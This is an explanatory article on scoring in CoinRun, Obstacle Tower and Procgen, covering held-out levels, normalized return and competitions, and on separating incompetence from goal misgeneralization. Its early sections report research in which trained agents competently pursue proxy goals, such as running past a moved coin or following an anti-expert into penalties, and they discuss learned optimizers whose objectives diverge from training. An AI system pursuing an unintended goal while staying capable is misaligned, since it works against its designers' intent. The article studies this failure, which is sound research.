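# Held-out return in CoinRun, Obstacle Tower and Procgen: telling incompetence from pursuit of the wrong goal

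## Agents, levels, return and the two ways to fail

CoinRun, Obstacle Tower and Procgen test how well a computer program learns to play video games. CoinRun and Obstacle Tower are single games, while Procgen is a set of 16 that includes a version of CoinRun. Researchers released the three tests between December 2018 and December 2019. In all three, a program practises on some levels of a game, and researchers then record its score on levels it has not played before. A low score can mean that the program is unable to play the new levels, or that it plays them well but pursues something that earns no points. Researchers have since found several ways to tell these cases apart, all described in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

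Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* as a much simplified relative of platform games like *Sonic the Hedgehog*. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles stand between them, and touching one kills the character.

### Policy, reward and return

The agent is the program that controls the character. At every time step it receives an observation and picks an action. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, the observation is a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and there are 15 actions to pick from. The agent's policy is a rule that uses the observation to give each available action a probability, and the agent draws an action according to those probabilities. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

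The reward is a number that the game outputs after each step. In CoinRun it is zero except when the character touches the coin, when it is 10 in Procgen's version. An episode is one attempt at a level. Under the original rules it ends when the character dies, collects the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, so it is either 10 or 0 in Procgen's CoinRun. Researchers average the return over many episodes (10,000 for each data point in the 2018 paper). An average of 7 means the agent got the coin in 70% of episodes.

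Training algorithms usually maximize the discounted return, a slightly different quantity in which a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number a little below 1. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999 because a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a CoinRun level. With that setting, the reward for a coin 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value.

The default training algorithm for CoinRun and Procgen is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It repeatedly plays a batch of episodes, then shifts the policy slightly toward the actions that turned out better than expected. PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much return is still to come from the present situation. The critic's estimate provides the baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic never picks an action, as jbkjr and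 Langosco (2021) point out in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, so a trained actor can move toward situations where its critic estimates a low return.

### Levels, seeds and held-out levels

A level is one layout of the game. Levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program called a level generator builds each one from a seed. The seed is an integer that fixes all of the generator's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), the generator in Procgen determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when other creatures appear. The supply of levels is practically endless. CoinRun accepts 2^32 seeds, about 4.3 billion, and an agent that trained with no limit on the number of levels saw roughly 2 million different ones.

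With so many levels available, researchers could keep some out of training and use these held-out levels only for testing, as is standard in the rest of machine learning. This was far from standard in reinforcement learning in 2018, when the most common benchmarks still used the same environments for training and testing, so an agent could do well by memorizing. The generalization gap is the difference between the return on training levels and the return on held-out levels. A small gap doesn't prove skill, since a policy that presses buttons at random will score about equally badly on both sets. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend the gap only as a supplement to the held-out return.

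Testing is zero-shot when the agent gets no further training on the test levels, as in CoinRun. An earlier benchmark built on *Sonic the Hedgehog* allowed agents a million time steps of practice on the test levels before scoring them.

### New levels and changed levels

A level can be new to an agent in two senses. In the first, the layout is new but comes from the same generator as the training levels, so it shares whatever features the generator always produces. This is the case in the standard Procgen setup, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, where the agent trains on 200 randomly chosen seeds and then plays seeds drawn at random from the full range. CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that has learned to get the coin and an agent that has learned to reach the right-hand end will therefore head for the same spot on every level the generator can produce,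 and adding more held-out levels does not help to tell them apart.

Now suppose someone rewrites the generator so that the coin can lie anywhere the character can reach. The two agents part ways at once.

Making the coin movable changes the level distribution, which is the probability of each possible level. A policy's expected return over a distribution is its average return when levels come up with those probabilities. The ordinary Procgen test draws training and test levels from the same distribution. With the movable coin, the test levels come from a different distribution, and researchers call this a distribution shift, or testing "out of distribution". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) made this change to CoinRun and notes that Procgen originally used the same distribution for training and testing.

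When the held-out levels come from the same distribution as the training levels, the gap between training and held-out return measures overfitting, which is how far the agent has adapted to the particular levels it practised on. A test on a changed distribution can also show which of the generator's regularities the agent relied on, provided the change breaks those regularities. For example, changing the contrast of the picture tests whether the agent can still make out the level, but it reveals little about whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the wall behind it, because the coin is still in front of the wall.

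### Incompetence and the wrong goal

The true goal is what the designer wants the agent to do and what the agent is rewarded for in training. In CoinRun, it is to collect the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses "proxy goal" to mean a different goal that calls for much the same behaviour in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. In CoinRun, "reach the right-hand end of the level" is a proxy goal.

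An agent has a capability failure when it does nothing effective in the new situation. In CoinRun, such an agent dies on an obstacle or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues (ICML 2022) produced this kind of failure by altering the contrast of the images the agent received.

In the other case, goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but pursues a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but it mostly ran straight past the coin. An episode in which it misses the coin earns 0, as does one in which the character dies at the first obstacle.

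A single agent can show both failures, depending on what changes after training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moves around a three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order varies between episodes, and the agent does not know it at the start. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert, a second character that visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles easily, but it followed the anti-expert and received repeated penalties, even though its observations included them.

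This example also shows why the distinction matters outside of scorekeeping. The competent follower ended well below zero, while an agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have ended with 0 or 1. This difference can't appear in CoinRun, where returns never fall below 0 because there are no negative rewards.

Saying that an agent "pursues" a goal describes its behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor any desire for it. (The formal definitions use different criteria for counting behaviour as goal-directed.) Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct, as in CoinRun, where the game rewarded only the coin throughout training. In reward misspecification, by contrast, the designer writes a flawed reward and the agent scores well on it while doing something the designer never wanted,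 whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward that trained it.

### Where the distinction came from

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the idea, which predates the experiments, to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 he distinguished "benign" failures, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly, from "malign" ones, in which the system remains capable and works toward an unintended end.

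*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws the same contrast for a narrower case, a trained network that itself runs a search, weighing possible plans by some internal objective. That objective might match the training reward only on the training distribution, in which case the network's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". In the paper's toy example, an agent earns 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the doors or reliably go to the red objects. This thought experiment, published two years before the CoinRun experiment, has the same structure, with the door corresponding to the coin and redness to the right-hand end of the level.

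Hubinger and colleagues call a system robust to distributional shift if it continues to do well on its training objective outside the training environment. By that definition, neither the agent that runs capably to red objects nor the agent that bumps into walls is robust, so the term does not distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence.

Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, took this up in *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short forum note of 30 August 2019. The framing came out of work on the longer paper but was not included in it. The note proposes treating robustness as two quantities instead of one. The first is capability, or how competently the system acts in the new situation. The second, which Mikulik called "alignment", is how well the system's objective still agrees with the one that training rewarded. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin has high capability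 and low alignment. Mikulik matched his two failure modes to Christiano's benign and malign failures. He also concluded that more robustness is not always better, which a single scale obscures. For some systems, he suggested, one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

He acknowledged that nobody yet had an obvious way to measure the two axes, whereas a single scale can be measured by the drop in performance on the training objective between familiar and unfamiliar situations. A reader posting as William_S proposed measuring capability by inferring what reward the system seems to be maximizing in the new situation, training a fresh system on that reward until it does equally well, and counting the training steps. The axes are also less independent in practice than they look on a diagram. An agent that dies at the first obstacle gives almost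 no evidence about where it was going, so its objective can be judged only if it has kept some of its competence.

The experiments followed in June 2021, when Jack Koch (the jbkjr of the forum post) and Lauro Langosco, with three collaborators, reported the CoinRun result and several others. They called these "objective robustness failures", a term Hubinger had used the year before. The 2022 conference paper called them "goal misgeneralization" instead. Langosco and colleagues took that term from Shah and colleagues to keep the field from having two terms for one phenomenon and to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. The old term could cause that confusion because "objective" is also the usual word for the reward function a designer writes down, so a failure of the objective sounds like a mistake in writing it. Langosco and colleagues also kept their term separate from the vocabulary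 of learned optimization, because an agent can misgeneralize its goal without running any internal search.

The 2022 paper still uses two older terms, "intended objective" for the true goal and "behavioral objective" for whatever a given agent appears to be optimizing. A behavioral objective is close to a proxy goal, but a proxy goal exists in the game whether or not any agent follows it. CoinRun has more than one proxy goal, since "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" both lead to the coin in training.

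## How CoinRun, Obstacle Tower and Procgen computed their scores

In 2018 the usual test for a game-playing agent was the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a collection of games for the Atari 2600 home console. Researchers trained and scored an agent on the same game. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) points out that the console has no system clock that could seed a random number generator. The same moves therefore always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorizing them. Some researchers added noise to prevent this, for example with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues argue that such fixes are superficial, because the agent keeps encountering nearly identical situations.

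The *Sonic* benchmark had few levels to divide between training and testing. Agents struggled to generalize from the small training set, which made progress hard to measure. CoinRun, Obstacle Tower and Procgen avoid this shortage by using level generators.

### CoinRun

CoinRun has the simplest scoring of the three. Since the coin at the far right is the only source of reward, an agent's average return is a fixed multiple of the share of levels it finishes. The generator picks each level's difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences the number, length and height of the level's sections, and how often obstacles appear.

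In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues measured generalization in these steps:

1. Generate eight sets of training levels, containing 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 levels. For a ninth agent, set no limit and draw a new seed for every episode.
2. Train one agent on each set with PPO for 256 million time steps. At the start of each episode, pick a level from the set at random.
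3. Stop training and let the agent play without any further learning. Average its results over 10,000 episodes for the training score and another 10,000, on held-out levels, for the test score.
4. Do all of this five times, with new training sets each time, and report the mean and standard deviation.

Every agent trained for 256 million steps, however many levels it had. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so each agent played at least 256,000 episodes. The agent with 100 levels therefore played each level at least 2,560 times on average, which gave it plenty of opportunity to memorize them.

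The researchers ran the procedure with two neural networks. Nature-CNN, familiar from work on Atari games, is a small network with three convolutional layers, and IMPALA-CNN is deeper. The table gives the percentage of levels each network solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, held-out | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
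| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues concluded that agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and still noticeably with 16,000. Those thresholds come from the smaller network, Nature-CNN, whose generalization gap was 12 percentage points at 4,000 levels and 1.7 points at 16,000. The gap narrowed partly because the network's training score fell by about 10 points as the number of levels grew. With IMPALA-CNN, the gap was already below 2 points at 4,000 levels, and at 16,000 it was smaller than the spread between repeated runs. How many levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network as well as on the game.

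Cobbe and colleagues wanted a number that researchers could try to improve, so they fixed the training set at 500 levels, where the gap between training and held-out scores was large, and compared methods. Several techniques from ordinary machine learning raised the held-out score, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and data augmentation, which here covered random rectangles of the picture with a solid colour. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these.

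"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced CoinRun, also introduced two other games and repeated the measurement on them. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered over a larger level. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting all of them gives another 9. Agents overfit when trained on up to about 4,000 levels. In RandomMazes, the agent must find the goal in a maze while seeing only a small patch of it. Overfitting was worse in RandomMazes. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents solved 99% of those but 87% of new ones.

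The percentages above are for the original CoinRun and don't apply to Procgen's version. An agent needs to know its speed to play well, and a single picture does not show it, so the original game painted the character's velocity as two small squares in a corner of the picture. Procgen's version leaves these out, which according to Cobbe and colleagues makes the game significantly harder.

### Obstacle Tower

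Juliani and colleagues wanted a harder test than the two-dimensional games. In Obstacle Tower, the agent moves through a three-dimensional building and must climb as high as possible. Each generated tower is one level in the sense used so far, and its floors are stages within that level. Each floor has a starting room and an ending room, and there may be enemies, obstacles, puzzles and locked doors between them. The layouts become more complex on higher floors.

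A whole climb is one episode. It ends when the agent touches a hazard such as a pit or an enemy, runs out of time or reaches the top. Completing floors and collecting blue orbs adds time to the clock.

Obstacle Tower offers two reward functions. The sparse one gives a reward of 1 only for completing a floor. The dense one also gives 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key. Juliani and colleagues trained their agents with the dense reward because they saw no significant learning with the sparse one. They reported the number of floors solved in an episode as the score, so the 0.1 rewards influenced what agents learned but did not count toward the result.

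They defined three test conditions:

- **No generalization**: train and test on one fixed tower.
- **Weak generalization**: train on 100 towers and test on five others. Evaluate on each of the five towers five times, with different random seeds for the agent.
- **Strong generalization**: do the same, but also give the test towers a visual theme that the agent has not seen. Themes differ in their textures and the shapes of objects. In the published experiment, the training towers used the "Ancient" and "Moorish" themes and the test towers used "Industrial".

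Obstacle Tower's weak generalization condition corresponds to the ordinary CoinRun test, where new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. Its strong condition adds a distribution shift, which the standard CoinRun and Procgen protocols lack. The shift changes only the game's appearance, not its rules or aim.

For the human comparison, fifteen Unity employees with no particular background in such games played, and their first five minutes counted as training. Juliani and colleagues trained agents with PPO and Rainbow for 20 million steps each. Rainbow learns to estimate the return of each possible action and reuses stored experience. The table shows the average number of floors solved.

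| Test condition | People | PPO, trained on 100 towers | Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | Rainbow, trained on one tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generalization | 15.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Weak generalization | 15.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Strong generalization | 9.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Rainbow did best on new towers when it had trained on 100 towers, but it got no further than the locked doors that first appear on floor 5. The version trained on a single tower climbed higher on that tower but solved only one floor on others, as it would if it had memorized the route. The comparison with people is a bit uneven, because people kept learning as they played, while the agents could no longer learn during the test. That learning raised the human average in the weak condition from 12.3 floors in training to 15.6 in the test.

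Unity then ran a public contest, the Obstacle Tower Challenge, from February 2019. Participants could train their agents on 100 towers, and Unity tested the agents on five more. The first round drew over 2,000 entries from more than 350 teams, according to Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge round 2 begins today*, and a team needed an average of five floors on unseen towers to advance. According to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*, Alex Nichol won with an average of 19.4 floors, ahead of a team from Compscience.org with 16 and Songbin Choi with 13.2. Three other entries reached 10 or slightly more.

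These were large improvements on the 3.4 floors of the best published baseline, and the winner beat the average of Unity's human testers. Nichol first trained a network to recognize objects such as doors and boxes, then trained the agent to imitate recordings of human play. Finally, he used the game's reward and a variant of PPO to improve the agent while keeping it close to the behaviour it had copied. Unity likened his result to that of experienced human players, but Choi, who became an expert at the game during the contest, put human performance at around floor 30. By then a tower had 100 floors, so about 80% of it remained unsolved.

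The contest tested only weak generalization because, Unity explained, its baseline agents had performed "catastrophically" in the strong condition. Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020), in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, later tested an agent on unseen themes, using the approach that had earned them seventh place. They trained it on 100 towers in three themes, cutting each tower to ten floors to save computing time. The agent reached floor 8.66 on average on the training towers, about floor 6 on new towers in the same themes, and only about floor 1 in the two themes it had not seen. New themes thus lowered its average by about five floors, nearly twice as much as new layouts did. The averages come from three training runs and a small number of test episodes, but the difference is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

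### Procgen

Procgen tests agents on 16 games because it is hard to know from a single game whether a result applies to learning in general. Some are platform games like CoinRun, while others are mazes, shooters or variations on arcade classics such as *Frogger*. They all use the same 15 actions and the same picture size, so researchers can train one kind of agent on every game without redesigning it.

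Procgen is also fast. On the same computer, Pleines and colleagues measured 5,375 steps per second in Procgen's version of CoinRun and 43 in Obstacle Tower. This difference matters a lot when each training run takes tens or hundreds of millions of steps.

Every game has an easy and a hard setting. Cobbe and colleagues describe two measurements. For sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given amount of play, it trains and tests on the full distribution of levels. For generalization, the steps are as follows:

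1. Choose a training set of 500 levels on hard or 200 on easy, separately for each game.
2. Train a new agent on each game, for 200 million steps on hard or 25 million on easy.
3. Test each agent, without further learning, on levels drawn from the full distribution.
4. Average the return for each game, normalize it and take the mean over the 16 games.

A draw from the full distribution could in principle return a training level, but there are so many levels that this hardly ever happens.

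The choice of 500 levels was a compromise. Cobbe and colleagues first trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and in almost every game the agents overfit strongly to the small sets. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. (When agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, almost nothing carried over to new ones.) Running the whole series regularly would have taken too much compute, so they recommended a single training set just large enough for generalization to begin. Most agents therefore overfit under Procgen's test conditions, and a standard method normally scores well below the maximum.

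In many games, agents also did better on their training levels when the training set was larger. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to a larger set having more easy levels, where an agent can pick up skills that help with the difficult ones. Too small a training set can therefore lower the training score as well as the held-out score.

### Normalized return

Different games pay very different amounts. A perfect episode of CoinRun is worth 10 points, while a very good one of StarPilot, a shooter, is worth about 35 on the hard setting. A plain average would let StarPilot dominate, so Cobbe and colleagues rescale the return in each game:

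R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the agent's average return, and R_min and R_max are constants for the game and difficulty setting.

Procgen's R_min is the return of a policy trained with the picture masked out. The policy could learn which buttons were generally worth pressing, but could not react to anything on the screen. Its return shows how much reward an agent can get without seeing the game.

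The Procgen paper sets R_max in three ways. In 11 of the games, the highest possible return follows directly from the rules. In CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, it varies from level to level, so the researchers averaged the maximum over many generated levels. In StarPilot and FruitBot, the theoretical limit is easy to calculate but may be out of reach in practice, so they used the score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion steps. They had watched this agent play and judged it very close to optimal.

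| Game | R_min to R_max, hard | R_min to R_max, easy |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0 to 40 | 1 to 40 |
| BossFight | 0.5 to 13 | 0.5 to 13 |
| CaveFlyer | 2 to 13.4 | 3.5 to 12 |
| Chaser | 0.5 to 14.2 | 0.5 to 13 |
| Climber | 1 to 12.6 | 2 to 12.6 |
| CoinRun | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 to 19 | 1.5 to 19 |
| FruitBot | −0.5 to 27.2 | −1.5 to 32.4 |
| Heist | 2 to 10 | 3.5 to 10 |
| Jumper | 1 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
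| Leaper | 1.5 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| Maze | 4 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Miner | 1.5 to 20 | 1.5 to 13 |
| Ninja | 2 to 10 | 3.5 to 10 |
| Plunder | 3 to 30 | 4.5 to 30 |
| StarPilot | 1.5 to 35 | 2.5 to 64 |

Suppose an agent has an average return of 8 in each of three games on the hard setting:

- CoinRun: (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.60
- Maze: (8 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.67
- StarPilot: (8 − 1.5) / (35 − 1.5) = 0.19

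Its mean normalized return over the three games is 0.49. A return of 8 is decent in the first two games but poor in StarPilot. One more point would raise the normalized return by 0.20 in CoinRun but only 0.03 in StarPilot.

The difficulty setting matters too. With the easy constants, a return of 8 in StarPilot comes to only 0.09.

Normalized return is negative when an agent scores lower than the policy that saw nothing. That policy got the coin in about half of CoinRun levels, so an agent that gets it in 40% of levels has a return of 4 and a normalized return of −0.20.

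### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition on Procgen at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Participants submitted the code for training an agent and the organizers ran it, so they could hold everyone to the same limits of 8 million training steps and two hours on a single graphics processor. They could also use four new games that no participant had seen, so that nobody could tune a method to all the games in advance.

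The scoring changed from round to round. After a warm-up on CoinRun alone, the first round used three public games and one hidden game, and the hidden game counted for half of the score. The second round used six public and four hidden games, again with half of the weight on the hidden ones:

Score = 1/12 × (sum of R_norm over the six public games) + 1/8 × (sum of R_norm over the four hidden games)

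From this round on, agents could train on only 200 levels per game, and the organizers tested them on 1,000 random levels.

The ten best teams went on to a final evaluation on all 20 games, now weighted equally. It had a generalization track, which kept the limit of 200 levels, and a sample efficiency track, which removed it. The organizers trained and tested each entry three times per track and kept the best result. Taking the maximum favours methods whose results vary a lot between runs, and it gives a higher figure than the average that research papers usually report.

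A team from the Toyota Research Institute won both tracks, scoring 0.61 for generalization and 0.77 for sample efficiency. The organizers' PPO baseline scored 0.20 and 0.37. MSRL, which placed second for generalization, scored 0.53 using ordinary PPO with carefully tuned settings and a penalty on large network weights, so much of the gap between the baseline and the top score did not require a new algorithm.

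The two tracks ranked the entries differently. João Schapke came second for sample efficiency with 0.73, but eighth for generalization with 0.44. All ten finalists and the baseline scored 0.14 to 0.32 lower with 200 levels than with unlimited levels.

The scoring formula does not specify how an agent chooses its actions at test time. The agent can either sample from the policy's probabilities, as in training, or always take the most probable action. Team Gamma, one of the finalists, found that always taking the most probable action could leave the agent stuck in one place when a wrong action led back to the same situation, while sampling caused unnecessary deaths on new levels. The team chose to sample from a sharpened distribution, which favours the likelier actions more strongly, and its scores improved in every game.

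### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, mainly to compare learning methods and network designs. They most often use the easy setting. In *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues (2022) already described training on the first 200 levels and testing on the full distribution as common practice. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) does nearly the same, but starts its test seeds at 200 so that no training level is reused in testing.

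Other parts of the protocol have changed. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) train for 25 million steps on the easy setting, as the original 2019 paper did, but for 100 million on the hard setting, half the original number. They test each agent on 2,500 episodes and repeat the training five times. They combine the results with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. The original paper used a plain mean.

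Recent scores remain far below 1. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on all 16 games for 25 million steps each. Their best agent, which represents game situations in a curved space that suits branching structures, had an interquartile mean score of 0.40 on the test levels, compared with 0.35 for the best version that used flat space.

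The competition winner's higher score of 0.61 is hard to compare with the earlier figure, because the competition included four extra games, averaged results differently and counted only the best of three trials. The winner also had only 8 million steps to learn each game. All of these numbers come from networks that learned each game from scratch under tight limits on practice, so they are better evidence about learning methods than about how well AI can play such games.

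The small picture may account for some of the missing score. At 64 by 64 pixels, it can be hard to tell which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish. Trumpp and colleagues built Procgen-HD, a version that can draw the same games at other resolutions. Sharper pictures did little for the standard IMPALA network on the easy setting, but they helped a modified network called Impoola, which averages each visual feature over the whole picture before choosing an action. With each network at its best resolution and size, Impoola scored 28% higher than IMPALA. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects.

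Other recent papers use Procgen for purposes that have little to do with its original test. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports returns on the 200 training levels because it studies how well agents learn in training. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) uses six of the games to study whether training stays stable. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), agents learn Maze and Heist by imitating recorded play instead of from rewards. The paper describes these two as the hardest Procgen games for generalization and says that most earlier methods had barely improved on a random walk in them.

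*PlayTrain* (2026) goes further and replaces the games with JavaScript versions written by a language model. It scores each agent on eight held-out level seeds, which is very few for a game that an agent either wins or loses. If an agent wins about half of its levels, the standard error of its success rate is about 18 percentage points with eight levels, 1 point with 2,500 episodes, and 0.5 points with the 10,000 episodes used in the CoinRun paper. Variation between training runs adds to this error.

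Procgen scores from different papers may differ for reasons unrelated to the agents. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, checked how the published code of 12 Procgen projects computes test scores. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and all 11 sample actions from the policy when testing agents trained with PPO or related methods. In nine of those 11, the code that runs the test does not explicitly select sampling. Six projects, including the original Procgen code, compute the test score during training as a running average over recent episodes, so the score mixes several successive versions of the policy.

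Keshari trained PPO agents on eight games for 8 million steps and compared the two ways of choosing actions, using the same agents and levels. He also tested a policy that acts at random. In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, the agents averaged a return of 5.93 when they drew their actions from the policy and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one. The random policy averaged 1.17. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action was slightly better, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. These agents had little training and some were weak, and the difference should shrink as a policy becomes more certain of its actions. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, a recent paper, tests with the most probable action, so the difference matters in practice.

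A normalized return of 0 corresponds to R_min, which originally meant the return of a policy trained without seeing the screen. Such a policy usually does better than random button-pressing. Trumpp and colleagues equate a normalized return of 0 with a random policy, Klein and colleagues refer to R_min as random performance, and *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* calls it the minimum achievable reward, but none of these quite matches the original definition. In CoinRun on easy, Keshari's random policy had a return of 3.28, or −0.34 on the normalized scale, and the lowest achievable return is 0, or −1. An agent can therefore beat random play by a clear margin and still have a normalized return below 0, as Keshari's Dodgeball agents did with −0.02.

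In Heist, a maze where the player needs keys to reach a gem, Keshari's agents beat random play only on the levels they had trained on. After 25 million steps, their average return on those levels was 6.94, about twice that of random play. On held-out levels, they averaged 3.00 and random play averaged 3.15.

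## Why held-out return does not show how an agent failed

Keshari's Heist agents scored slightly below random play on new levels. They may have wandered, got stuck in corridors, or collected keys without ever going for the gem. We can't tell from the average return which of these happened. The reason is easiest to see in CoinRun, because it has only one reward.

### Four outcomes and two scores

Once someone has moved the coin away from the right-hand end, an episode of CoinRun can go four ways. The agent collects the coin, dies, gets stuck partway, or reaches the end without the coin. Let *c*, *d*, *s* and *m* be the shares of episodes that go each way. Then:

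*c* + *d* + *s* + *m* = 1

mean return = 10*c*

The return determines *c* and the total share of failures, 1 − *c*, but not how those failures divide into deaths, stalls and missed coins.

Here is an invented example. Three agents play the same 100 levels with moved coins, and each collects 50 coins.

| Invented agent | Collected the coin | Died | Got stuck | Reached the end without the coin | Mean return |
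|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy agent | 50 | 44 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hesitant agent | 50 | 6 | 42 | 2 | 5 |
| Runner | 50 | 3 | 1 | 46 | 5 |

The clumsy agent cannot cope with the obstacles. The hesitant agent survives but stops making progress, perhaps in front of a pit that it never jumps. The runner copes with nearly every obstacle but picks up a coin only when one happens to be on its route. All three have a mean return of 5 and a normalized return of 0. An agent's 50 failures could be divided among these three kinds in 1,326 ways, all with the same return.

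Playing more levels would not show how an agent failed. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the mean from 0.5 to 0.05, but this only makes the estimate of *c* more precise. The generalization gap doesn't distinguish the three agents either. If they all get the coin in 95% of their training levels, they all have a gap of 4.5.

Even episode length may not distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from an incompetent one. *CoinRun videos*, a web page of recordings, shows an agent that trained with the coin always at the end of the level and then played levels with the coin anywhere. It dodges monsters and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, and then the episode runs out of time with no reward, as it would for an agent stuck halfway.

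The three agents need different remedies. The clumsy agent needs to get better at obstacles. The hesitant agent might only need a different way of choosing actions at test time, since always taking the most probable action can leave an agent stuck. The runner needs training levels in which the coin is not always at the end. More practice on the usual levels would not help it.

In some games, part of the missing return comes from bugs rather than the agent. PyPI's *Procgen Benchmark*, the software's download page, lists known bugs that the developers left in place to keep published results reproducible. In about 7% of Jumper levels, the player starts on top of an obstacle or the goal, and the episode ends after one action, nearly always with a reward of 0, so even a perfect agent would average well below 10. In about 0.5% of CaveFlyer levels, the player dies at once whatever the agent does.

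### High scores with the wrong goal

The runner's fault lowers its return only because someone moved the coin. On CoinRun's own held-out levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, the runner would collect it nearly every time. The best agents in the CoinRun paper by Cobbe and colleagues solved 98.3% of new levels. This is strong evidence that they could handle the obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they were pursuing the coin or the right-hand end.

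On ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that runs competently to the right gets the full return, so a low return probably indicates a capability failure. On levels with moved coins, a low return can come from incompetence or from pursuing the wrong goal.

In some games, a low score on ordinary levels may not mean that the agent is incompetent. An agent trained on only 200 levels can learn a pattern that holds in those levels by chance and nowhere else. Suppose the carrot in Jumper lay above the starting point in most of an agent's training levels. The agent might learn to climb, and on new levels it would climb skilfully away from carrots that lay below it. Its low score would look like a failure to learn the game. Such coincidences become rare with thousands of training levels, but the patterns that the generator builds into every level remain.

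### What a policy can earn without the picture

An agent may need to know very little to earn some reward. Procgen's R_min is the return of a policy trained with the picture masked out. In CoinRun, this policy earned 5 out of 10, so it finished half of the levels without seeing a coin, an enemy or a pit.

The Procgen paper does not describe how the masked policy behaved. It probably went right and jumped, but this is an inference from the rules of the game. The character always starts at the left and the coin always lies at the right, so the character always needs to go right. The paper's default network has no memory. If the masked policy used that network, it received the same input at every step and could learn only one fixed set of probabilities for the 15 actions. Keshari's random policy, which favors no action, got the coin in only about a third of levels on the easy setting.

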